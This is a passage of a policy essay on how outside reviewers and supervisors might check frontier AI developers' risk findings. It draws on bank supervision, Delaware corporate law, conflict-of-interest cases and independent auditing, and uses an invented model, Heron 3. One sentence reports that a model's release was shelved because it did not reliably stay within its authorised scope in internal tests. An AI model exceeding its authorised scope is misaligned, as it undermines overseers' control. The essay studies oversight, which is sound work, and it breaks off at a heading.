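A government supervisor could compel developers to let their models be challenged. In 2026 two professors at the Wharton School, Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, proposed supervising the leading AI companies as banks are supervised. Examiners would work inside the companies, industry fees would pay for them, and the Senate would confirm the supervisor's leaders. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post that attacks the plan as another bureaucracy, quotes the professors' argument that banks are "too dynamic for one-time approval". The same is true of AI developers, which give their systems new tools and change their safeguards after release.

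*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the research organisation GovAI, describes supervisors as officials with powers to gather information and wide discretion in how they act on it. To judge threshold findings, they would need both the risk report and the developer's working papers, including any tests it planned but never ran. They would also need a credible response to a bad argument, as bank supervisors have when they make a bank return to the standard weights. Without an equivalent, an AI supervisor would have to either accept a weak finding or block the release entirely, and would probably accept too many weak findings. A standard set of safeguards would solve this, because a developer that failed to justify its own finding could still release the system with those safeguards.

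The supervisor should approve the method as well as the individual finding. The ECB's review took about five years, far longer than an AI system stays current. If a developer's novice trial and its way of combining expert estimates had already been examined, the supervisor could check the next release much faster. Developers would then need the supervisor's permission to make a material change to the method, as banks do.

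Supervisors can also compare companies, which no single developer can do. In the spirit of Plosser and Santos, a supervisor could ask several developers to assess the same AI system against the same threshold. If one developer consistently reported less risk than the others, the supervisor would have good reason to examine its method. Using an openly downloadable system would spare companies from sharing secrets with rivals, though a developer might assess it more honestly than its own. The use test would help with that problem. If a developer told investors that its AI could replace junior scientists but told the supervisor that it was little help to a novice, the supervisor should ask for an explanation. The two claims might be compatible, but the German banks' interest rates show why it is worth asking.

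The American regulators accept that a bank may urgently need a model before anyone has validated it, and recommend limiting its use in the meantime. Heron 3's developer could likewise have released the system to only a few vetted customers while it tested the remaining 24 novices.

None of this would make supervisors reliable. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, supports bank-style supervision of AI in his opinion piece *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, but he concedes that bank examiners have sometimes spotted dangers without acting effectively, and that pressure from the banks can distort their judgment. He adds that some administrations have tried to take away examiners' discretion and reduce supervision to checklists. He suggests moving lead examiners to a different company every three years, compared with the OCC's limit of five. Banks are tested against imaginary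 crises that they can't rehearse, and he would similarly make each AI company show that its staff could shut down a system in a scenario they had not seen.

### Without daily outcomes

Estimates of catastrophic risk can't be tested against daily outcomes, which is the main limit on copying banks. Researchers could show that German banks had understated their risk by looking at whether thousands of borrowers repaid or defaulted. An AI developer could understate the risk of a catastrophe for decades without any outcome revealing the error.

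Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, a critic puts it at 1%, and ten years pass without one. The probability of that result is 99.0% if the developer is right ($0.999^{10}$) and 90.4% if the critic is right ($0.99^{10}$). Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now be about 52% confident in the developer's. Reaching 95% confidence on this evidence alone would take about 325 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

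A reviewer can still test parts of the developer's case. If the developer says its filters block 99% of dangerous requests, the reviewer can secretly send 250 such requests and count how many get through, as a bank supervisor counts exceptions. The error rates are the same as in the traffic-light table, but the reviewer doesn't have to wait a year for more data. With 1,000 requests and an alarm at 15 failures, a filter that really blocks 99% would set off the alarm about 8% of the time, and one that blocks only 98% would fail to set it off about 10% of the time. These figures assume that the requests succeed or fail independently. That assumption fails if there is a universal jailbreak, because an attacker who finds one can get nearly everything through, so the reviewer also needs skilled people to look for one.

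Expert judgment can also be partly tested. When a model's design relies heavily on experts, the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators recommend comparing its output with real outcomes to check the experts' judgment. For example, three months after Anthropic's staff survey, someone could have compared the participants' three-month forecasts with what Claude Opus 4.6 was doing by then. Developers could also have their experts forecast the results of each trial before it starts. Experts who did this for the 2025 biology trial learned that they had overestimated novices' success. But an expert who predicts trial results well may still be wrong about how a determined attacker would behave over several months, because no trial measures that.

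## Checking only the process, as the business judgment rule does

Under the business judgment rule, when shareholders sue over a decision that lost money, a judge usually checks how the directors made it, not whether it was a good one. This is much more deferential than bank supervision, where a supervisor who distrusts a bank's estimate can impose a different one. Delaware's version of the rule matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations.

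### The presumption

In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), a shareholder challenged an employment contract that a parking company had given Leo Fink, who owned 47% of its stock. Fink would be paid even if he became unable to work, and he had allegedly picked the directors who approved the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court found these allegations insufficient. It said courts presume that directors "acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company.

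A lawsuit then runs roughly as follows:

1. The shareholder must produce facts that undermine the presumption. The law firm Simpson Thacher quotes a later case, *Brehm v. Eisner*, in which the court listed the ways to do this. The directors had a personal interest or lacked independence, acted in bad faith, or reached the decision by a grossly negligent process.
2. If the shareholder fails, the decision stands unless it has no rational business purpose. As H2O's *Aronson v. Lewis* puts it, courts leave even bad decisions in place.
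3. If the shareholder succeeds, the directors must normally prove that the transaction was entirely fair.

The gross negligence standard is easy for directors to meet. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, judges intervene only if directors have "drastically departed" from what a careful person in their position would do. Judges look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it, and whether they took expert advice.

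### Two hours at Trans Union

The most famous board to lose this protection was that of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, proposed selling the company to the investor Jay Pritzker at $55 a share. He had calculated how much a buyer could afford to borrow but hadn't worked out what the company was worth. Pritzker agreed and wanted an answer within three days.

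Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday without telling most of the directors why. He spoke for twenty minutes, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. The chief financial officer said that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range, but that his studies were not a valuation. The directors approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening without having read it, while hosting a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

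In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), reprinted in H2O's *The Duty of Care*, the Delaware Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the directors had been grossly negligent. It did not rule that $55 a share was too low, and left the fair value to a lower court. The shares had been trading at about $38, and four of the five outside directors were chief executives, but neither fact excused the directors, because the board had no sound basis for judging what the company was worth. The majority also refused to count what the directors learned in the four months after their decision, much as judges refuse an agency's late reasons under *Chenery*.

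Directors may rely on reports from their officers, but the court required "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's talk didn't qualify as a report because he was describing a document he had never seen. Whenever a safety committee hears a summary of test results, it likewise matters whether the presenter has read them.

Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies' charters exempt directors from damages for carelessness. Such clauses are now standard, and H2O doubts that a Delaware court would impose liability on the same facts today. *Van Gorkom* is therefore a better guide to what a bad process looks like than to whether directors will owe damages for one.

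### The duty to oversee

A board can also fail by never hearing about a danger. *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) concerned a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly broken the law, leading to a four-year government investigation. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system brings them the information they need. To win, a shareholder must show that the directors set up no such system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so the charter clauses on carelessness don't protect the directors. Allen still called the claim possibly the hardest in company law to win.

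A lawsuit by a shareholder of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, got further than most such suits. Listeria in the company's products killed three people in 2015. Management knew of ten positive tests in 2014 alone, but the board minutes contained no discussion of listeria until after the first recall. The directors had heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, let the shareholder's claim proceed, noting that the board allegedly had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring management to report on it. The directors replied that regulators inspected the plants and that employees had safety manuals. Strine answered that this showed only that management was following routine requirements. An AI developer could likewise have an excellent testing team and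 outside evaluators while its board knew nothing about their results.

In 2021 another Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no procedure for getting safety complaints to the directors. They also alleged that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash, treating it mainly as a public relations problem. Zurn allowed the claim to continue on both grounds. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

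Both rulings came early in their cases, when judges must assume that the shareholder's well-supported allegations are true. Neither judge decided how much listeria testing was enough or what design the 737 MAX should have had. Strine wrote that the court was not examining how effective a reporting system had been. He cited an earlier case in which shareholders sued General Motors' directors after defects in the company's cars killed people. GM had a system for reporting risk to its board, and the judge dismissed a complaint that amounted to saying the system should have been better.

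Under this test, Anthropic's directors probably wouldn't be in breach over the bioweapon filters missing from its contractor platforms, since a reporting system can exist without catching every problem.

Delaware judges are also more willing to apply *Caremark* to lawbreaking than to ordinary business risk. For example, they dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars in subprime losses. California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a developer's board to argue that a misjudged capability threshold was just a business risk.

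### How directors should act and when judges step in

A judge can uphold a decision under the business judgment rule without finding that the directors behaved well. *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review* (Eisenberg, 1993) examines how these two kinds of standard came to differ in company law. A standard of conduct describes how a director should act, for example with the care of a reasonably prudent person. A standard of review, such as gross negligence, is the test a court applies when it reviews what the director did. A director who skims an important report may fall short of reasonable prudence without being grossly negligent.

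Some scholars doubt that there are really two standards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (2020) calls the divergence "ostensible" and describes it as Eisenberg's error. Either way, the distinction is useful for an AI reviewer because it prevents a press release from reporting "we found no grounds to object" as "the developer was careful."

It also suggests that outside reviewers should be stricter than Delaware judges. Much of the gap between the two standards exists because a finding against a director could ruin them personally. Since METR can't make anyone pay damages, it can apply the standard of conduct directly and say that a committee should have read the test results, even if no court would punish the members for not reading them.

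### Do the reasons for restraint apply to AI?

Judges usually justify the rule by saying that they lack business expertise, that shareholders chose the risk, that liability would discourage useful risk-taking, and that hindsight misleads. Judge Ralph Winter made the last three points in *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals case.

The argument from expertise, already weak for specialist evaluators, also does little to justify deferring to directors. A board member with a career in banking has no special ability to judge whether a model can help someone grow a virus, so deferring to the board makes sense only if it listened to people who have that ability.

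The argument that shareholders chose the risk is sound in ordinary business. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a project with a 40% chance of bringing in $400 million. The project will probably fail, but on average it makes a profit of $60 million. An investor with small stakes in a hundred such companies wants all of them to go ahead, knowing that around sixty will lose their money.

The project might also have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs $200 billion, almost all of it to strangers. That is an expected loss of $200 million, so the project would do more harm than good on average. If the company is worth $10 billion and the disaster would wipe it out, the shareholders' share of that expected loss is $10 million, which still leaves them with an expected gain of $50 million. A board that served only its shareholders could therefore approve the project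 after a faultless process.

People outside the company never agreed to take this risk and can't diversify it. An investor can spread the risk that any one AI developer fails by owning part of every developer, but someone exposed to every developer's models bears the risk of a disaster from each of them.

Fear of liability could hurt outsiders too, because they may benefit from medicines or security tools that an overcautious board would hold back. This is a reason to count the benefits of a release while still examining its harms. The business judgment rule protects directors from claims about the company's interests, but it gives the company no defence when neighbours whose river it has polluted sue under ordinary negligence law.

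A reviewer who knows about a disaster can judge the developer unfairly in hindsight, whoever the victims were. The *Van Gorkom* approach of judging directors on the information reasonably available at the time applies to developers with little change. Concern about hindsight gives reviewers little reason for restraint before a release, when there is no outcome to mislead them.

### Who owes duties to whom

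OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to account for outsiders' interests in their corporate structures. Each is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter.

The Delaware statute gives those people very little to enforce. Directors owe them no duty on account of their interest. A balancing decision is proper if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. This test is close to the business judgment rule. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they must together own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

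OpenAI accepted stricter terms when it restructured in October 2025 with the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On safety and security questions, its directors must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. This weakens the usual argument for deferring to directors, that shareholders accepted the risk, because the directors were supposed to disregard shareholders' returns when making safety decisions.

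OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its members owe their duties to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and attorneys general enforce those duties. When OpenAI's restructuring took effect, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Most of the other Foundation directors sat on both boards.

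Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to eventually choose a majority of its board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their duty is to the Trust's purpose, which matches the company's. But the directors they elect owe the same duties as any other director and don't have to follow the trustees' wishes. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent.

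On paper, both companies easily pass *Marchand*, since OpenAI has a dedicated committee and Anthropic's risk reports go to its board and the Trust. A reviewer would learn more from the minutes, which would show whether the directors received bad results along with the good ones and what they asked about them.

### Two committees consider Heron 3

Suppose the developer of Heron 3, the invented model, needs a board committee's approval before release. On the morning of the vote, Lindqvist, the head of safety, gives the members a two-page summary. Lindqvist writes that three tests found no serious help with biological weapons and that experts judge the risk to be low, but doesn't mention that the developer cut the novice trial short or that one assessor, Osei, put the chance of crossing the threshold at 14%. The members ask about the launch date and approve the release within half an hour.

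The committee had two more pages to read than Trans Union's directors did, and Lindqvist, unlike Van Gorkom, knew her subject. A Delaware judge might well find that the members relied on her in good faith. Even if the judge disagreed, a standard charter clause would probably protect them from paying damages. An AI reviewer should still reject the decision, because nobody asked how large the trial was or whether any of the experts disagreed, and without those answers the committee had no good way of knowing whether Heron 3 was safe.

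A more careful committee gets the full record a week ahead and hears from Osei in person. It postpones the release so that the laboratory can test the remaining 24 novices. The completed trial shows an average gain of 7 points, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 17.3. The members discuss the result and note that outside specialists never got a complete protocol out of the model. They vote four to one to release the model with standard safeguards and record their reasons.

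A judge applying the business judgment rule would uphold this decision almost immediately. Yet the developer had promised precautions if there was more than a 5% chance that the true gain was at least 15 points, and for someone with no other evidence, the completed trial implies a chance of about 6%. The extra testing made the model look slightly more dangerous, and the committee released it anyway. The specialists' failure might justify the release, depending on how skilled they were and how long they tried, but a reviewer who checks only the process would not consider whether it did.

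## Deciding whether commercial conflicts end deference

The careful committee that released the hypothetical Heron 3 read the whole record and heard from the model's main critic. A reviewer might still want to know what the members stood to gain by voting yes. A developer earns nothing from a model before releasing it and may lose customers to rivals while it waits. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that the companies racing to build the most powerful models also evaluate their safety and decide which failures matter.

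According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, those companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in potentially major stock market listings. On 29 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. At that valuation, a delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost its owners about $14 billion.

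Many of the people who judge risks at AI companies own shares in them, because the companies pay staff partly in stock. Suppose a scientist on the biology team holds $4 million in stock, and a three-month delay would cut the share price by 3%. If her judgment that the model is too dangerous caused that delay, she would lose $120,000. Even if she is scrupulous, she may find the reassuring evidence a little more convincing than she otherwise would.

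### Three legal answers

Delaware judges normally presume that directors acted properly, but directors who stand on both sides of a deal lose the presumption and must prove that the deal was entirely fair. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). A conglomerate called Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and offered the other shareholders $21 a share. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal had used UOP's information to study the price. They concluded that anything up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal, since paying $24 instead of $21 would lower its expected return only from 15.7% to 15.5%. UOP's outside directors never saw the study, and the board accepted $21 after four business days.

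The Delaware Supreme Court said entire fairness covers both fair dealing and fair price. Fair dealing includes the timing of the deal, who started it, how the sides negotiated, and what the directors and shareholders knew when they approved it. The court found that Signal had not dealt fairly, but added in a footnote that the result might have been entirely different if independent UOP directors had bargained with Signal at arm's length.

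Later judges developed the footnote into a way to restore deference. From 2014, a controlling shareholder buying out the others could regain the presumption by making the deal conditional, from the start, on approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Delaware's legislature relaxed these requirements in March 2025, after several well-known companies had left the state or threatened to. Either approval is now enough for most deals with a controlling shareholder, although taking a company private still requires both. The committee must have at least two disinterested directors and the power to reject the deal.

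A Delaware court wouldn't apply entire fairness review to an ordinary decision to release a model. Judges look for a benefit that a director gets and other shareholders don't, whereas a profitable release enriches all the shareholders and may harm people outside the company. A reviewer can still borrow the method.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a milder answer in *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008). MetLife both decided and paid claims under Sears's disability plan, so it saved money whenever it refused one. Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with a serious heart condition, claimed under the plan. MetLife encouraged her to tell the government that she couldn't work, and received most of the back pay she won as a result. It then stopped her benefits, saying she could do a desk job.

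Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that judges should still defer to such an insurer, but should count the conflict as one factor, which can break a tie when the others are closely balanced. The conflict matters more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and less, perhaps hardly at all, if it separates its claims staff from its finance staff or penalises mistakes whichever side they favour. Glenn won partly because MetLife had stressed a medical report that supported refusal and hadn't given its own experts all the evidence.

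Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that Glenn should win, but would have counted the conflict only if there was evidence that it had affected the decision. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought Breyer's balancing was full reassessment in disguise.

Courts sometimes openly insist on a fresh decision. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor who tried alcohol cases was paid his costs only when he convicted the defendant. He fined Tumey $100 and made $12 from the case. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction regardless of the strength of the evidence, because Tumey was entitled to a judge with no stake in the outcome. The equivalent for an AI developer's risk judgment is a full reassessment by an outsider.

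### Should developers lose deference?

The case for full reassessment is that the conflict affects every threshold decision and nearly always favours release. Comparing companies won't expose all of the bias, because rivals are under the same pressure, and if they all shade their estimates by the same amount, none will stand out.

One objection to ending deference because of commercial conflicts is that a conflict present in every case cannot help distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Another is that the reviewer may know less than the developer, so the reviewer's cruder but unbiased estimate would be better only if the developer's bias is large.

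The sorting objection is true of the conflict by itself, but a reviewer also knows which answer the developer gave. Suppose that one in five models that reach a close review has really crossed the threshold. An impartial developer would misjudge 10% of the models on either side. A conflicted developer misses 30% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags only 2% of the safe ones. Bayes' rule then gives these chances, all based on invented error rates:

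| Developer's finding | Chance the model has crossed, if the developer is impartial | Chance if it is conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| "Not crossed" | 2.7% | 7.1% |
| "Crossed" | 69% | 90% |

Under the 4.8% limit worked out earlier, a reviewer with no other evidence could accept a finding of "not crossed" from the impartial developer but not from the conflicted one. But a finding of "crossed" is more believable from the conflicted developer, because it had a reason to say the opposite.

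Reviewers should therefore treat the two findings differently. Anthropic acted against its commercial interest when it applied precautionary ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, as did OpenAI when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattack. An outsider has little reason to reopen either decision. OpenAI arguably deserves more credit for shelving the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision the *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

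The credit should depend on how much the developer gave up. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-6 Astra two days after classifying it as Critical, so it gave up much less by applying the label than it would have by cancelling the release. Some investors may even be impressed to hear that a model is dangerously capable. Credit for one finding also shouldn't carry over to the next. Anthropic accepted that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, but its finding on CB-2 was the convenient one and needs separate evidence.

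The most useful thing to borrow from entire fairness is its burden of proof, which would fall on the developer. A reviewer who knows less than the developer may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but can still find that the developer hasn't shown the model is below it. This largely answers the objection about reviewers' knowledge. It also gives the developer a reason to share its evidence, since any gaps count against it.

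The developer should have to justify a "not crossed" finding, and the reviewer should use *Glenn* to decide how far to defer to the developer. Heron 3 is a suitable case because its completed trial put the risk slightly above the developer's own limit, while the outside specialists' failure suggested the risk was below it. If the head of safety, Lindqvist, would get a bonus for a spring launch, the reviewer should treat that conflict as a tiebreaker in favour of precautions.

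Full reassessment is worth the effort when the model is near a threshold, the developer has done little about its conflict, and the reviewer has enough evidence to form a view. A pattern of mistakes that favor the developer would also justify it. The one-sided follow-ups to Anthropic's staff survey are worryingly similar to MetLife's selective use of medical evidence, even if Anthropic meant well.

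### Earning deference back

A developer can't separate its chief executive from its finances, so the separation recommended in *Glenn* has to apply to the people who estimate the risks. Their bonuses shouldn't depend on a release, and they could submit their probabilities before learning the launch date. The developer could keep those numbers unchanged in the record whatever management decides.

Shares are harder to deal with. A company could let its assessors exchange their shares for cash at a price fixed well before the decision, but an assessor who expects the price to double may refuse. The company could then let only those who accept make the final estimate. It would lose some expertise, although those who refuse could still give evidence.

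Penalising mistakes in both directions, as Breyer suggests, requires some way to find them, such as retesting last year's models. A team that had repeatedly underestimated its models' risks should have to explain why, just as it would if it had delayed a harmless model.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the nearest thing to an independent Delaware committee. But its members owe their duties to the nonprofit, which received a stake of about 26% in the company in the 2025 restructuring, so it gains when the company does. Delaware's 2025 law presumes that directors of listed companies are disinterested in a deal if their boards have found them independent under stock exchange rules. Those reviewing AI developers' risk judgments shouldn't copy that presumption. The exchange rules test a director's ties to the company, and a director with no such ties may still want a charity that owns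 part of the company to prosper.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, are better placed to act as a check, but they don't approve releases. If "not crossed" findings required their consent, and they had their own technical advisers, Anthropic would have a strong claim to more deference.

These safeguards needn't be perfect. In the invented example, suppose they cut the share of dangerous models that the conflicted developer misses from 30% to 15%, but raise its false alarm rate from 2% to 6%. The chance that a model called "not crossed" has in fact crossed then falls from 7.1% to 3.8%, which is below the limit. The developer would still have to show that the safeguards reduced its errors.

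### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Giving the judgment to an outsider helps little if the outsider has a conflict too. The best experiment on this problem took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative at 473 plants and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

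For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team went back to repeat some of the measurements ("back-checks"). In the second year, auditors could also earn more by being accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

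Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their honesty seems to have depended heavily on who chose and paid them. But the researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

### Who pays the AI evaluators?

In autumn 2026, the AI companies were still choosing their own reviewers, and in one case paying them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though the company concedes that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool.

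On the day of that announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve research organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The more than 100 signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have no owners or governors from the AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold none of its equity, but a consulting firm that owns no shares can still be keen to please a valuable partner.

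Nonprofit evaluators have different financial ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce took no money from the companies and had done no paid evaluations. The policy doesn't let donors dictate its findings, but it would be awkward for Transluce to publish a report that led Anthropic employees to stop donating, since it could lose about a third of the next year's income.

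NPR reports that METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so philanthropy can evidently support a large evaluator. But METR has also said that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Anthropic requires some separation inside METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR still has an interest in being invited back.

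The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has been the harshest critic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how staff, board members and donors connect the Forum's members to one another and to the industry. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's voluntary standard. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers, that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't stop companies from using future access as leverage.

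Connections like these don't prove that anyone softened a finding, and METR did publish significant objections to Anthropic's arguments. People who can test a frontier model have often worked at a company that builds one, so a ban on all past ties would leave very few reviewers. An evaluator could more easily close the gap about job offers, by requiring staff to report any approach from the company under review and taking anyone who wants to pursue it off the review.

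Control over publication is another source of pressure. Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it normally redacts only confidential information.

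In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online journal Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's terms are a real improvement on the veto Anthropic held over its earlier reviews, but the selection problem remains because a company that dislikes one evaluator's reports can invite a different evaluator next time.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

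Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

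Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any company secrets. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says all three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found a serious breach of trust that the researchers' open letter didn't mention. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it agreed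 with the letter's call to keep advanced models monitorable. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut off METR has not come true; OpenAI named METR an embedded assessor in November. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is probably right that staff will speak less freely whatever happened. Employees who aren't sure what is allowed will avoid saying even some things that are.

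The developer and reviewer could agree in writing beforehand what staff may disclose, and the developer could promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement. Reuters reports that METR has proposed private staff interviews, which would also help. If the developer then dismissed someone who had dealt with the reviewer, an independent person could check the stated reason against the agreement.

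### Copying Gujarat

Proposals resembling the Gujarat reforms already exist in Europe and America. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its AI capital spending, or an estimated $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run it, advised by industry and civil society. The payments would need to be binding, because companies that could reduce their contributions after a bad report would regain much of their influence.

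Random assignment is more controversial. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors chosen by their clients with the credit rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. He notes that randomisation would remove this temptation, but also the competition that is supposed to drive auditors to improve. For biological weapons, the obstacle is simpler because very few organisations can do the work. A fund could still choose between two or three qualified teams, which would be better than letting the developer choose.

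Governments have so far left much of this open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessors without defining independence or specifying how to handle conflicts. Desai's company sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the standards she recommends, but the accord does omit both points. California passed two laws on AI auditors that month, one on standards and one creating a registry. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the laws, still sees a possible conflict in evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess.

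Back-checks could start without any new fund or law. A second team would rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. If the first team had misreported five results, and rerunning a misreported test always exposed the error, the chance of catching at least one would be about 67% ($1 - 0.8^5$). With ten misreported results, it would be 89%. Reruns couldn't settle a judgment like CB-2, because there is no correct reading to compare it with. But the second team could write its own conclusion from the same evidence before seeing the first team's, and the two teams could publish any disagreement.

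## Judging reasonableness without an agreed standard of care

Even an impartial reviewer needs a standard to judge the developer against. Lawyers use "reasonable" in two senses, and a developer can satisfy one without the other. A court reviewing an agency's decision calls it reasonable if adequate reasons support it. A court hearing an accident case calls conduct reasonable if it met the standard of care, which is the level of caution the law requires.

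Suppose the developer of Heron 3, the invented model, had promised precautions only if the chance of crossing the threshold exceeded 40%, instead of 5%. Its assessors' estimates, none higher than 14%, would then easily support the release, and a reviewer who checked only the reasoning would find little wrong. The developer would have been careless in choosing 40%, but the reviewer needs a standard of care to say so, and frontier AI developers have no agreed one. Courts have often had to find a standard when nobody had written one down.

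### The tugs without radios

The easiest substitute for a written standard is custom, what others in the same trade usually do. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a harbour of refuge in fair weather, ran into a gale, and each lost a barge. Radio forecasts had predicted stronger winds, and several other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs had only the crews' own radios, which didn't work. Hand (1932) recounts in *The T. J. Hooper* that the trial judge blamed the tugs because working radios would have warned them in time.

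Judge Learned Hand and his colleagues on the appeal court agreed, although, according to the extract in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

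That last remark went further than the case required, because Hand found no settled custom. Some tugs had radios and some didn't, so he could say that the first group was right. This narrower reasoning may be more useful to a reviewer. If one AI developer takes a precaution at modest cost, its rivals should be able to explain why they don't.

### Weighing cost against expected harm

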